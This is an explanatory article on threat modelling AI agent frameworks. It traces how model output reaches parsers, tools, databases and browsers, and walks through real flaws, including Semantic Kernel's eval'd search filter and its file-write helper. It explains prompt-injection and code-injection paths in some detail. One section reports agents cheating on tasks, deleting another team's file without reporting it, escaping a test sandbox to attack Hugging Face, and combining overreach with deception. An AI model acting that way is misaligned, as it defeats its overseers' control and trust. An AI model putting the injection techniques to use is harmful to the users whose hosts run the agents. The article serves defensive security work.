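# Threat modelling AI agent frameworks: finding the places where model output is executed

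## How does a model's text become an action?

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent framework is software that connects the model to tools, parses its output and carries out the actions the output specifies, such as running a program, querying a database, writing a file or sending an email. LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel are libraries that developers build into their own applications. Other agents, such as OpenClaw and Nanobot, are finished programs that run directly on a person's computer. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as privileged software because they have the same access as the person who starts them to files, the browser, stored passwords and the shell (the program that runs typed commands).

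Threat modelling means working out what a system does, what could go wrong, who could cause it and what its builders will do about it. The result is a structured account called a threat model. For an agent, it needs to cover every execution surface, which is any place where software interprets model output, or data shaped by model output, and does something beyond showing text. A search filter is a less obvious execution surface than a tool that runs commands, because it looks like plain text handling. If a team's threat model omits an execution surface, or shows it only as a flow of text, the surface is unrecognised, and the team has probably not asked what a hostile or mistaken output could do there.

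### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks an agent for the weather in Paris. The framework first assembles a prompt, the complete text that the model will receive. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the prompt includes an announcement that tools are available, formatting instructions, the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions. A tool is a function that the framework offers to the model. Its definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and parameters for the model to fill in. The prompt includes this definition but not the tool's code. The tool registry is the list of tools on offer while the system runs. The framework also adds the person's question to the prompt and, in many agents, retrieved documents, stored memory and the results of earlier tool calls.

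After the model produces text, a parser has to find any tool call in it. Parsers are ordinary programs, and often simple ones. In the prompt it constructs, Anthropic tells the model that regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, will process its output. The *hermes tool parser* in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, checks the output for a marker that opens a tool call. If the marker is there, the parser extracts the marked passage by pattern matching and loads it as JSON, a common notation for structured data. Otherwise, it treats the entire output as content. The model writes the marker itself, so its own output determines whether a passage is treated as prose or as an instruction to other software.

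The framework's dispatcher then matches the tool's name to a function and calls it with the arguments from the parser (the values that fill the function's parameters). Here the weather function contacts a forecasting service and returns a temperature. The framework adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model may then write another tool call or an answer in plain language. If it writes an answer, the loop ends and the person reads that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

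"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. OpenAI's *function calling* describes much the same sequence in five steps, with the application executing the code. The developer's own program therefore usually performs the action, with whatever permissions that program has. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where a single request may trigger several searches or executions before any reply reaches the application. The developer usually sees a record of what ran only afterwards. A threat model that covers only the developer's own code would miss that part of the loop.

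### One tool call, part by part

Once the model has written it, the weather request might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_17",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "input": { "location": "Paris" }
}
```

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains what the three fields are for. Different programs read them:

| Part of the text | Program that reads it | What the program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Braces, colons and quotation marks | Parser | Turns the text into named fields |
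| `name` | Dispatcher | Selects the function to call |
| `input` | The weather function | Puts "Paris" into a query to the forecasting service |
| `id` | The code that runs the loop | Matches the result to this call |

The forecasting service also reads the word "Paris", so the value passes through at least three programs after it leaves the model, and none of them has to show it to anyone. Claude often writes a sentence alongside a call, saying it will check the weather, and an application can display that sentence while sending the structured call to the dispatcher.

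Developers can require a call to fit the tool's schema, the formal description of its parameters, but how strictly the software enforces this varies. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the program guarantees matching arguments when the developer requires a tool call, but in automatic mode the model writes freely and the arguments may be malformed. Matching the schema ensures only that an argument has the right form. The weather tool's schema would specify that `location` is a string, which allows nearly any text. Whether a given string is harmless depends on what the function does with it. A function that compares it with a list of cities can do little damage, but the risk is much greater if the function pastes the string into a line of code and runs it. Microsoft found its own Semantic Kernel doing this in the code behind a hotel search.

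### The same output in a chatbot and in an agent

If a person asks how to free some disk space, a model might respond with a command that deletes the wrong folder. In a chatbot, the command only appears on the screen. The person may spot the mistake or run the command anyway, but nothing is deleted unless they run it. In an agent with a command tool, the parser finds the call and the dispatcher passes it to the tool, which deletes the folder, perhaps before anyone has read the command.

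A chatbot and an agent can use the same model and produce identical output, but they differ in the software around the model. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) notes that unsafe output from a conventional chatbot may remain text, while in an agent it can influence commands, files, browser actions and databases. A product with a chat window can still run tools behind it, so the window is a poor guide to which kind of system one is using.

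For the same reason, testing the model covers only part of the risk. In Microsoft's view, the model in such cases works as designed when it turns language into structured calls, and the vulnerability is in how the framework and its tools rely on the result. Zhang and colleagues give examples of sound components that fail to help. A model's refusal has no effect if the parser strips it out. Nor does it help to have a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and programs that code can reach, if the dispatcher picks up a tool from outside it. In the local agents they studied, every stage runs with the agent's full privileges, so no internal barrier would contain a fault in any stage.

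### The vocabulary of threat modelling

A threat model often starts from a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's components and the data that moves between them. The analyst marks the trust boundaries on the diagram, the points where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted or more privileged one. Zhang and colleagues drew such a diagram for OpenClaw and found three main boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and add-on skills, and where the agent connects to the network. At each boundary they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component mediates between the two. In the weather example, the hand-over from the dispatcher to the weather function is a boundary of the second kind.

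STRIDE is a checklist of six types of threat that an analyst looks for at each boundary. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as another person or system), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action when there is no reliable record of it), information disclosure, denial of service (making the system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers beyond one's own). In their source code audit, Zhang and colleagues left out denial of service, because it generally shows up only when a program runs, and repudiation, because it concerns the integrity of logs. How well the checklist works depends on the diagram. If the diagram labels the arrow from the model to the application "reply text", an analyst may not think to look for elevation of privilege there.

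Code analysts use the terms "source" and "sink". A source is where untrusted data enters a program, and a sink is a sensitive operation that the data may reach, such as running a command or writing a file. A guard is a check or limit between the two, such as an allowlist of permitted values, a restriction to certain folders, or a sandbox. In an agent, model output is also a source, because anything in the prompt may have shaped it.

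Cui illustrates how the three fit together with three agent tools that contain the same command-execution operation. In the first, input from the agent reaches the operation directly. The second overwrites the input with a fixed value, so the model has no influence on what runs. In the third, the input reaches the operation but must first pass an allowlist. A search for dangerous operations would flag all three, though only the first is plainly worrying. The third may still be unsafe, because its allowlist could be incomplete. Cui therefore reserves the word "vulnerability" for cases where further evidence supports it, such as how the tool is deployed and whether an attacker can control the input.

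One of the worst outcomes is remote code execution, in which an attacker can run code of their choice on someone else's machine. Defenders keep track of such flaws with CVE numbers, which each identify one publicly recorded vulnerability, and CWE numbers, which each identify a type of weakness. For example, CVE-2026-26030 is the hotel-search flaw in Semantic Kernel. CWE-94 is code injection, which Zhang and colleagues cite for a parser that evaluates a model-written argument as code.

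The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to external tools and data. It lets a team add tools that someone else wrote and runs. The control plane is the interface that people or programs use to configure an agent system or tell it to start processes, and it is distinct from the interface that serves the system's users.

### Who can steer the output

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, so the attacker does not need access to the agent. This can work because the agent loop combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page's text into one prompt, and the model has no dependable way to tell which of them it should obey.

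Models differ widely in how well they resist indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, includes a benchmark for it in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney, reports some of the results. Over 15 different attacks, the chance of a hijack was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even the lowest rate leaves a risk, because an attacker who can plant text on many pages need only succeed once. Microsoft advises developers to treat any tool parameter that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

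The user is a second possibility, and a more direct one, because the user's words go straight into the prompt. How much this matters depends on whose machine the agent runs on. Someone who misuses an agent on their own laptop mostly harms themselves, but on a company's server they may reach other customers' data or a shell that the company never meant to offer. Persistence also helps, since a determined user can make hundreds of attempts. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, participants broke the safeguards of the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts and those of the least resistant in 11.4%.

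Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents on 12 realistic, attack-free tasks in areas such as customer support and office work. The institutes checked for data leaks, for instance because an agent ignored who would read its message or shared more than the task needed. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use, but they show that ordinary work can produce harmful tool calls.

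Fourth, a model may pursue its task, or the score attached to it, by means that the user or developer has forbidden. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating, and the Frontier Hazard Tracker measures it as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it interferes with the program that scores it, meets the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, or goes where it isn't allowed. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse when they compile software. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

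OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates means little, but the difference between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan selected the scenarios itself, and the rates are not estimates of how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

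A team that picks a model for its resistance to prompt injection may still get one that cheats. Google's Gemini 4 family includes the models that best resisted prompt injection, but Faisal reports cheating rates of 8.0% to 19.5% for the family, at least ten times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Agents have also behaved this way in real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to beat the test. No outside attacker had told them to. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of those cases combined overreach with deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really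 bad* holds 3,607 reports from public posts, 622 of which an automated classifier labelled as destructive actions. Nobody has verified these reports, and people post about disasters more readily than about uneventful use, so the collection gives some indication of the variety of failures but very little of how common they are.

It is often hard to tell from the outside whether an agent cheated or made a mistake. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the label "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive. Motive matters less for a threat model than one might expect, because the execution surface exists whoever steers it. In the build cache, the same delete function would have removed the same file if a planted instruction, a careless user or a misread file name had prompted the call. The cause does affect which guard to choose. A filter for injected instructions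 addresses only the planted instruction, whereas a rule in the delete function against removing files that another team is using would have prevented the loss in the actual incident and in all three hypothetical ones.

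## Which parts of an agent system interpret model output?

The delete function in the shared build cache was plainly dangerous because its purpose was to delete files. Other programs that act on model output, such as database engines, web browsers and the parser itself, are harder to recognise. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) sorts 41 recorded flaws in open-source AI software into five classes by how a model takes part in the attack. The right-hand column below names the program that usually acts as the interpreter.

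| Class | Flaws | Program that interprets the output |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | A language interpreter, such as Python |
| Generated database queries | 7 | The database engine |
| Tool choice and arguments | 7 | The dispatcher and the tool it calls |
| Rendering of output | 4 | The web browser or other display software |
| Parsing or dispatch of output | 3 | The tool-call parser or similar framework code |

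Exploiting any of the 41 requires a model, and this condition excludes many flaws in AI software. CVE-2024-11394, for example, affects Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. A crafted model file can run code while the library loads it, before the model produces any output. Teams still have to fix such flaws, but they won't find them by following model output.

Five researchers classified the flaws by hand, and some could fit two classes. The difference between four rendering flaws and three parsing flaws therefore means little.

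### Code and database queries

In the largest class, a model writes program code or a formula and the framework runs it. LangChain's LLMMathChain, an early example, answered arithmetic questions by asking the model for Python code and running it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official record of the flaw, prompt injection could make versions up to 0.0.131 run arbitrary code through Python's `exec` function. `exec` runs any program the model returns with the application's own permissions, though a developer who expects arithmetic such as `37 * 12` may think of the output as data.

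The same mechanism is harder to spot in Langroid, another Python framework. Its LanceDocChatAgent answers questions about stored documents using a query plan, a structured object whose fields the model fills in. One field, `dataframe_calc`, holds a calculation to perform on a table. It looks like an ordinary text field in the plan's definition, but the agent passes it to the data-analysis library pandas, which evaluates it as an expression. An attacker who could influence the field might run commands on the host, according to *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

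Langroid's developers responded in version 0.53.15 by sanitising the input against the most common attacks and adding warnings to the documentation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) describes a critical flaw in two other Langroid components, whose sandbox for model-written expressions was incomplete when developers switched on full evaluation. Developers who filter the input to a general-purpose evaluator have to anticipate every harmful expression. Allowing only a short list of named calculations, such as sum and average, would avoid that problem, but users could then request only those calculations.

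Database queries carry a similar risk, with the database engine as the interpreter. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, had a component that answered questions about JSON data. The model wrote a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the component passed it straight to the SQLite database engine. SQL can change and delete records as well as read them, and SQLite can create new database files. Developers can easily overlook this because the component takes a question and returns rows of data. *CVE-2024-12911* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of flaws in open-source software, lists file creation and denial of service as possible results. On a company's main database, a similar design could expose or alter other customers' records if the application's account has access to them.

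Ma and colleagues asked AI agents to repair this flaw, and one failed repair illustrates why the interpreter matters more than the text. The agent added a filter that blocked dangerous keywords, but it also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as part of a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured SQLite to refuse the unsafe operation itself while allowing legitimate reads. SQLite can identify the operation a query will perform without relying on keywords.

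### Tool arguments and rendered output

A tool call can do harm without containing any code. Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties* (2025) concerns mcp-markdownify-server, an MCP server that converts PDFs, web pages and other material into Markdown. In versions before 1.0.0, a crafted prompt could make its `get-markdown-file` tool read arbitrary files on the machine running the server, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025).

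In this case the dispatcher interprets the tool's name, and the tool and the operating system interpret the file path. The path determines which file the server opens, but a developer may overlook this because the tool only takes a short string and returns text, without writing or running anything. If the file holds passwords or keys, they enter the model's prompt, and a later tool call could send them elsewhere. A schema check would have accepted the path to a password file, but a rule confining the tool to one folder would have blocked it.

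When model output is rendered, the interpreter is often on the user's own computer. ChuanhuChatGPT is a web interface for chat models, and a 2024 version had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let an attacker run a script in another person's browser. NVD's *CVE-2024-3402 Detail* attributes the flaw to inadequate checks on model output. The developers had tried to validate user input, but model output went to a chat display with sanitisation switched off, so if the model produced HTML containing a script, the browser ran it. Such a script can generally read the page and send requests in the user's name. Because the application stored the message, the script could also run when someone opened the saved conversation.

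It is easy to overlook that displaying model output can execute it, since the two seem like opposites. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that earlier surveys often treated the model as the end point of an attack. They focus more on how a model can pass an attack on to other software and so revive older web flaws, including cross-site scripting.

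Rendering flaws were especially hard for repair agents to fix. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of agent and model, and 15 fixed none of these flaws. In ChuanhuChatGPT, one agent's patch sanitised the HTML in the normal message-handling code, which blocked three versions of the attack. But messages that the application had already wrapped for display bypassed that code and reached the browser unsanitised. The developers' fix restored sanitisation at the final display step, which every message passes through.

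### The parser

Model output can be executed while a parser is still working out what the model has requested. A flaw in vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a family of models for programming, made this possible. All the arguments in a tool call start as text, and the parser has to convert some of them into other types of value, such as numbers or lists. For types the parser did not support, it used Python's `eval` function, which evaluates text as a Python expression. This turns the text `[1, 2]` into a list of two numbers, but an expression can also start other programs.

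According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, vLLM reached this code only when automatic tool calling was on, the server used the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the parameter lacked a defined or recognised type. Whoever runs the server controls the first two conditions, and whoever defines the tool controls the third. Neither would have had an obvious reason to think they were allowing code to run.

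This flaw is unusual because the code would run before any tool did, even if the call named a tool as harmless as a weather lookup. A sandbox around the tools would not contain the code, and a request for the user's approval before each tool call would appear too late. Many teams run vLLM on a different machine from the application, often one that serves several applications, so a team could examine every tool in its own code and still miss a place on the model server where model output is executed.

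GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the advisory to 21 August 2025. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and the developers fixed it in 0.10.1.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the impact "important" rather than "critical" because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That requirement may offer less protection than it seems. If an application with valid credentials sends web pages to the model, an attacker without an account can plant an instruction on one of those pages, and the application will send it under its own login.

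Searching model output for a tool call can cause harm even if no tool runs. Another vLLM parser used a complicated regular expression to detect calls. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025), the work grows exponentially with length on some texts, and an attacker could use this to slow the service severely or make it unavailable.

Frameworks also parse data when they save and reload it. LangChain uses a reserved key, `lc`, to mark its own objects in saved data. Before versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, its saving functions did not escape this key when it appeared in ordinary data. LangChain could therefore mistake that data for one of its own objects, which an attacker could exploit to extract secrets, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). Cyata, the security company that reported the flaw, notes that model output can influence fields such as `response_metadata`, which many applications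 save and reload. A developer would probably regard such a field as a record and not expect loading it to create objects.

### Five boundaries inside an agent

Ma and colleagues examined the model's role in recorded flaws. Zhang and colleagues used the structure of an agent to find where it needs checks. They applied STRIDE to their diagram of OpenClaw and identified five boundaries, each with a check that the agent's code should make before data crosses.

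Suppose a user asks an agent to download an invoice from a web link, convert it to text and file it. The request could cross all five boundaries:

| Boundary | Question | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Text into trusted instructions | Is this text safe to include? | The invoice's wording enters the prompt |
| Argument into executor | Is this argument safe to run or load? | A file name becomes part of the command that converts the invoice |
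| Action into resource | Does this stay within its sandbox, folder or size limit? | The agent writes a file to the accounts folder |
| Data out to the network | Is this address, log line or error message safe to send out? | The agent requests the link |
| Caller into handler | May this caller use this function? | The user's request reaches the agent |

An executor is anything that runs or loads code, such as a shell or the part of an agent that installs add-on skills. A handler is the code that responds to a particular kind of request.

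A check at one boundary rarely helps at another. An agent might remove control characters from an invoice before adding it to the prompt, but that doesn't stop the model from later writing a dangerous file name. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided tampering between two boundaries, text into instructions and argument into executor. They classify a weakness by going through the five boundaries in order and stopping at the first one where the missing check belongs.

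Some of the OpenClaw cases involve data that few people would think to question. In one case, the agent inserted the name of the working folder into its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Folder names can contain line breaks and invisible characters, so a crafted name could pass for part of those instructions. In another, OpenClaw wrote a web address for the messaging service Telegram into an error message, which could disclose information to unauthorized people.

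### Where the two schemes overlap

Generated code and vLLM's use of `eval` both belong at the boundary between argument and executor, even though Ma and colleagues list them under different classes. Where a tool argument belongs depends on what it contains. A command belongs at that same boundary, a file path, such as the one in mcp-markdownify-server, belongs at the resource boundary, and a web address belongs at the network boundary. The stalled vLLM parser is also closest to the resource boundary, because Zhang and colleagues include size limits there.

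Database queries fit the scheme less well. They resemble arguments to an executor, but Zhang and colleagues list only command runners, code evaluators and loaders as executors. A reviewer who followed the list literally could miss the query that caused trouble in LlamaIndex. None of the five covers rendering. Zhang and colleagues wrote three rules for finding script injection in web pages, but kept them outside their scheme.

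Ma and colleagues' classes depend on where the model's output ends up, so none covers text that enters a prompt, even though many of their attacks begin with prompt injection. The classes also leave out callers who reach a function without permission, since an attacker who finds an unprotected interface may not need a model. This is a considerable gap for anyone securing a whole agent, because the most common weakness among the 446 OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues studied was authorisation bypass, where a program performs an action for someone who has no right to it.

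The origins of the two schemes also limit them. The classes come from recorded flaws, so they cannot include a kind of execution surface for which nobody has yet recorded a flaw. The boundaries come from a single agent that runs on a person's own computer, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to need changes for systems with several cooperating agents or long-term memory stores. For now, a team has good reason to use both, because the classes help it find the program that interprets an output and the boundaries help it decide which check should come first.

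### Three hard cases

It is not always obvious whether software is doing more than showing text.

A display that renders Markdown images is an execution surface, even if the page blocks all scripts, because model output can make the browser send a request. When the model writes an image's web address in Markdown, the browser requests the image from the server at that address. The model can put almost anything in the address, including a sentence from a private document, and whoever runs the server can then read that sentence in its logs. The user sees only a picture. If the application showed the address as plain text, the display would not be an execution surface. A clickable link is a borderline case because the browser may send nothing until the user clicks, although some applications fetch a preview of the page immediately.

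The image belongs in Ma and colleagues' rendering class. Zhang and colleagues' question about whether an address is safe to send out also applies. However, the browser makes the request, so a reviewer who checked only the agent's own network code would miss it. One possible guard is an allowlist of servers from which the page may load images.

A saved memory note raises a different difficulty. An agent might read a web page and save a note saying that the user wants invoices sent to a new address. Saving the note does more than show text, because it changes a file, but the change is trivial. The damage comes later, if the agent adds the note to another prompt and the model treats it as the user's wish. Zhang and colleagues count the memory writer as a sink for this reason. Ma and colleagues' scheme would probably register only the resulting email or payment.

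It makes sense to list the memory writer as an execution surface because a saved note can influence unrelated tasks weeks later and, in a shared system, other people's tasks too. A model also rereads the earlier messages in a conversation, but these usually affect only that conversation, and the term would be too broad to be useful if it covered every text that a model reads twice. Because of this longer and wider influence, it also makes sense to treat saved notes as untrusted data whenever the agent loads them.

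When one agent replies to another, the receiving agent's framework adds the reply to a prompt, and the model may respond with a tool call. The connection is therefore an execution surface whenever the receiving agent has tools, even though the reply looks like plain text.

Restricting the sending agent's tools does not contain the risk, because an agent that can only read web pages might pass a planted instruction to one that can make payments. Checking the sender's identity would not prevent this, since the sender may be entitled to make requests. The receiving agent also has to treat the message's content as untrusted. If the receiving agent has no tools and only writes summaries for a person to read, a message can affect only those summaries, but that changes as soon as someone gives the agent a tool.

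## How did a hotel search come to run code on its host?

On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published an account of two flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework. The developers had already fixed both. The first, CVE-2026-26030, let text in a search parameter run as code on the host, the machine where the agent runs. The second, CVE-2026-25592, let the model's output determine where on the host a file was saved, even though the agent ran its code in a remote sandbox.

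### From a city name to a Python expression

To demonstrate the first flaw, the researchers built a hotel finder. They put hotel records into Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which keeps records and their embeddings in the program's memory. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The researchers gave the model a tool called `search_hotels`, with a parameter for the city. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model fills in "Paris". A filter discards the hotels in other cities, and the program then uses the embeddings to find the best matches among the rest.

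Semantic Kernel made the filter by inserting the city name into a line of Python:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A lambda expression is a small function without a name. This one takes a hotel record, `x`, and checks whether its city is Paris. The framework had assembled the line as a string, so it used Python's `eval` function to turn it into a working function. `eval` also caused the flaw in vLLM's parser.

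Only the quotation marks separated the model's text from the code around it, and the framework did not check whether the text contained a quotation mark of its own. A search for hotels in the Italian city of L'Aquila would have caused an error, because Python would have taken the apostrophe as the end of the name and tried to read the remaining letters as code. But an attacker could choose the text after the quotation mark so that the whole line was valid Python and did something other than compare cities. In Microsoft's demonstration, a single prompt opened the calculator on the computer running the agent. The same method could have started a harmful program.

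Looking up a city doesn't require an interpreter, and Semantic Kernel's filter interface previously didn't use one. According to Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025), developers used to build filters from objects, with calls such as `equal_to("category", "AI")`, where both the field and the value are plain data. Version 1.34 replaced these objects with lambda expressions, which can express more complicated conditions and let a developer's editor catch mistakes early.

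Those are advantages when a developer writes the filter, and they add little risk because the application already trusts the developer's code. But when the model supplies a value at runtime, no developer is there to write the expression, so the framework built one from text and evaluated it. The change history in the source code (Microsoft, 2025) shows that the default filter function came from the same redesign, although the official record of the flaw doesn't list an earliest affected version.

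The redesign also made it easier to give a model a search function. A developer could now create the function from a collection of records with one call and add it to the agent with another. Someone building a hotel finder could do this without seeing the lambda expression or the call to `eval`.

### Forbidden names and permitted syntax

The framework's developers anticipated that a filter might contain hostile code. They wrote a validator that parsed each filter into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure, and rejected anything other than a lambda expression. It also rejected filters containing any name on a list of dangerous ones, such as `eval` and `open`. The framework also ran the filter without access to Python's built-in functions. The list was incomplete, and the other two measures did not block what it missed.

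Anyone who writes a blocklist, or list of forbidden names, faces the same problem as Langroid's developers, who had to anticipate every harmful expression. This is very hard in a language as flexible as Python, where a program can look up functions while it runs, and programmers can write the same operation in several ways or reach it through different libraries. New libraries may add more ways to reach it.

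Command filters have a similar weakness. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that an Adversa AI survey found ways past the filters in ten agents because the shell interpreted commands differently than the filters did. The problem was still appearing in November 2026, when OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026) tagged a command injection flaw in the agent framework ag2 with CWE-184, the category for incomplete lists of disallowed inputs.

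Mistakes in an allowlist are usually easier to notice than mistakes in a blocklist. If an allowlist leaves out a harmless kind of comparison, a legitimate search fails and somebody complains. Every ordinary search still works when a blocklist is missing a dangerous name, so nobody may notice until an attacker or a researcher finds the gap. An allowlist can still be unsafe if whoever wrote it permitted something without realising what it can do.

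The repaired filter relies mainly on allowlists. It accepts only certain kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic and Boolean logic (conditions joined by "and" or "or"), and only calls to approved functions. The only standalone name it allows is the lambda's parameter, which is `x` in the hotel example. The fix also includes a blocklist of dangerous attributes, the names that follow a dot in Python. A filter has to read some attributes, such as `x.city`, but others give access from a record to Python's internals.

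The developers may have reached this combination in stages. According to the release notes for version 1.39.2, reproduced on the release-tracking site NewReleases, a developer "inversed the filter logic" for in-memory stores, probably by switching to an allowlist. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links the final fix, in version 1.39.4, to a change that blocks dangerous attribute names, and the security company Miggo describes the same change from its reading of the code. If the fix did come in these stages, the first allowlist allowed too many attributes. A stricter design could accept only the fields the developer had declared for the records, such as the city and the price, but it would reject some more elaborate filters.

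The restricted syntax still permits Boolean logic, so a value that escaped its quotation marks could change which records matched, even if it could not start a program. This could matter a good deal, because Microsoft suggests in its documentation that developers can use search filters to exclude records a user should not see. A later version of the default filter function addresses this by passing the value through Python's `repr` function, which writes text as a properly quoted string. A quotation mark in the city name then remains part of the name, so a search for L'Aquila also works.

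An allowlist also has to be turned on. Elsewhere in Semantic Kernel, its developers added an allowlist of code modules that one component could load, but left it off unless someone using the framework found and configured it. They later turned it on by default. In a note on the change, Microsoft describes the new policy as "restrict first, let developers widen as needed".

### The download helper

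The second flaw was in SessionsPythonPlugin, a part of Semantic Kernel that lets an agent run Python in isolated sandboxes in Microsoft's cloud. Each sandbox has its own file system, and code inside it cannot access files on the host. An agent often needs to move files between the sandbox and the host, for instance to retrieve a chart that the code has drawn, so the plugin includes helper functions that run on the host and upload or download files.

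In the version of Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, developers offer a function to the model by marking it with the attribute `[KernelFunction]`, a label in the source code that other software can read. The developers had accidentally put this label on `DownloadFileAsync`, the helper that copies a file from the sandbox to the host. The framework therefore offered the helper to the model as a tool, along with a description of its parameters. One parameter, `localFilePath`, set where on the host the file would go, and the helper accepted any location.

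An attacker who could inject instructions could have the agent create a program in the sandbox with one tool and copy it to the host with another. If the agent saved the program in the operating system's startup folder, it would run when the user next signed in. The download helper was already on the host and copied the file across, so the sandbox did not fail and the code inside it never gained access to the host.

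The upload helper in both the .NET and Python versions had a similar flaw in the opposite direction. It accepted the path of any file on the host, so an injected prompt could make the agent copy passwords or keys into the sandbox, where model-written code could read them.

To fix the download flaw, Microsoft removed the attribute from the helper so that the model could no longer call it. Developers can still call the helper from their own code, possibly with a path that came from a model, so Microsoft also added a path check. The helper now works out the full path before comparing it with a list of permitted directories, because a path can start in a permitted directory and then leave it using `..`, which means "go up one level".

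Miggo found similar checks in the patched upload helpers. Developers who want uploads must now also enable them with the `EnableDangerousFileUploads` setting.

### Who was exposed

In both attacks, the attacker needed some way to influence the agent's prompt, but the other conditions differed. The table draws on Microsoft's account and the two official records, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) and *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026).

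| | CVE-2026-26030 | CVE-2026-25592 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable component | In-Memory Vector Store behind a search tool, with the default filter settings | SessionsPythonPlugin |
| Affected versions | Python package before 1.39.4 | .NET version before 1.71.0 |
| Record published | 19 February 2026 | 6 February 2026 |
| Type of weakness | Code injection (CWE-94) | Path traversal (CWE-22) |
| Workaround before upgrading | Avoid the store in production | Check file paths against an allowlist before each transfer |

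For the second workaround, a team could write a function invocation filter, which Microsoft's *What are Filters?* describes as code that runs each time the framework invokes a function marked for the model. This kind of filter, which is unrelated to search filters, could inspect `localFilePath` and stop the call if the path was not on the list.

Both records give a severity score of 10, the maximum. They also include assessments by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which noted no exploitation of either flaw. CISA made these assessments within days of each record's publication, more than two months before Microsoft explained the attacks in detail, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone exploited the flaws later.

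Some teams may have upgraded to the wrong version of Semantic Kernel for .NET, because an early form of the official record, preserved in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), gave 1.70.0 as the fixed version. The current record gives 1.71.0. It lists only .NET, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) includes versions of the Python package before 1.39.3, which fits Microsoft's account of the upload flaw. Upgrading the Python package to 1.39.4 fixes both flaws. Microsoft has since released a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, according to a project description that Meterian reproduces, but applications that still use Semantic Kernel need these upgrades.

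Someone may have exploited the search flaw before a team upgraded, so Microsoft advises teams to examine the period from the first deployment of a vulnerable version to the installation of the fix. The most useful evidence is on the host, where an agent process may have unexpectedly started a command shell or connected to an unfamiliar server. If a team finds anything suspicious, it should replace the passwords and access tokens the agent could reach, and investigate which other systems the host could have contacted.

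### A known surface and an accidental one

Semantic Kernel's developers wrote a validator for the search filter, so they already knew the filter could execute code. They would have learned nothing new by adding it to a list of dangerous places. They needed someone to try to bypass the validator, or to ask why comparing two city names required a general-purpose language.

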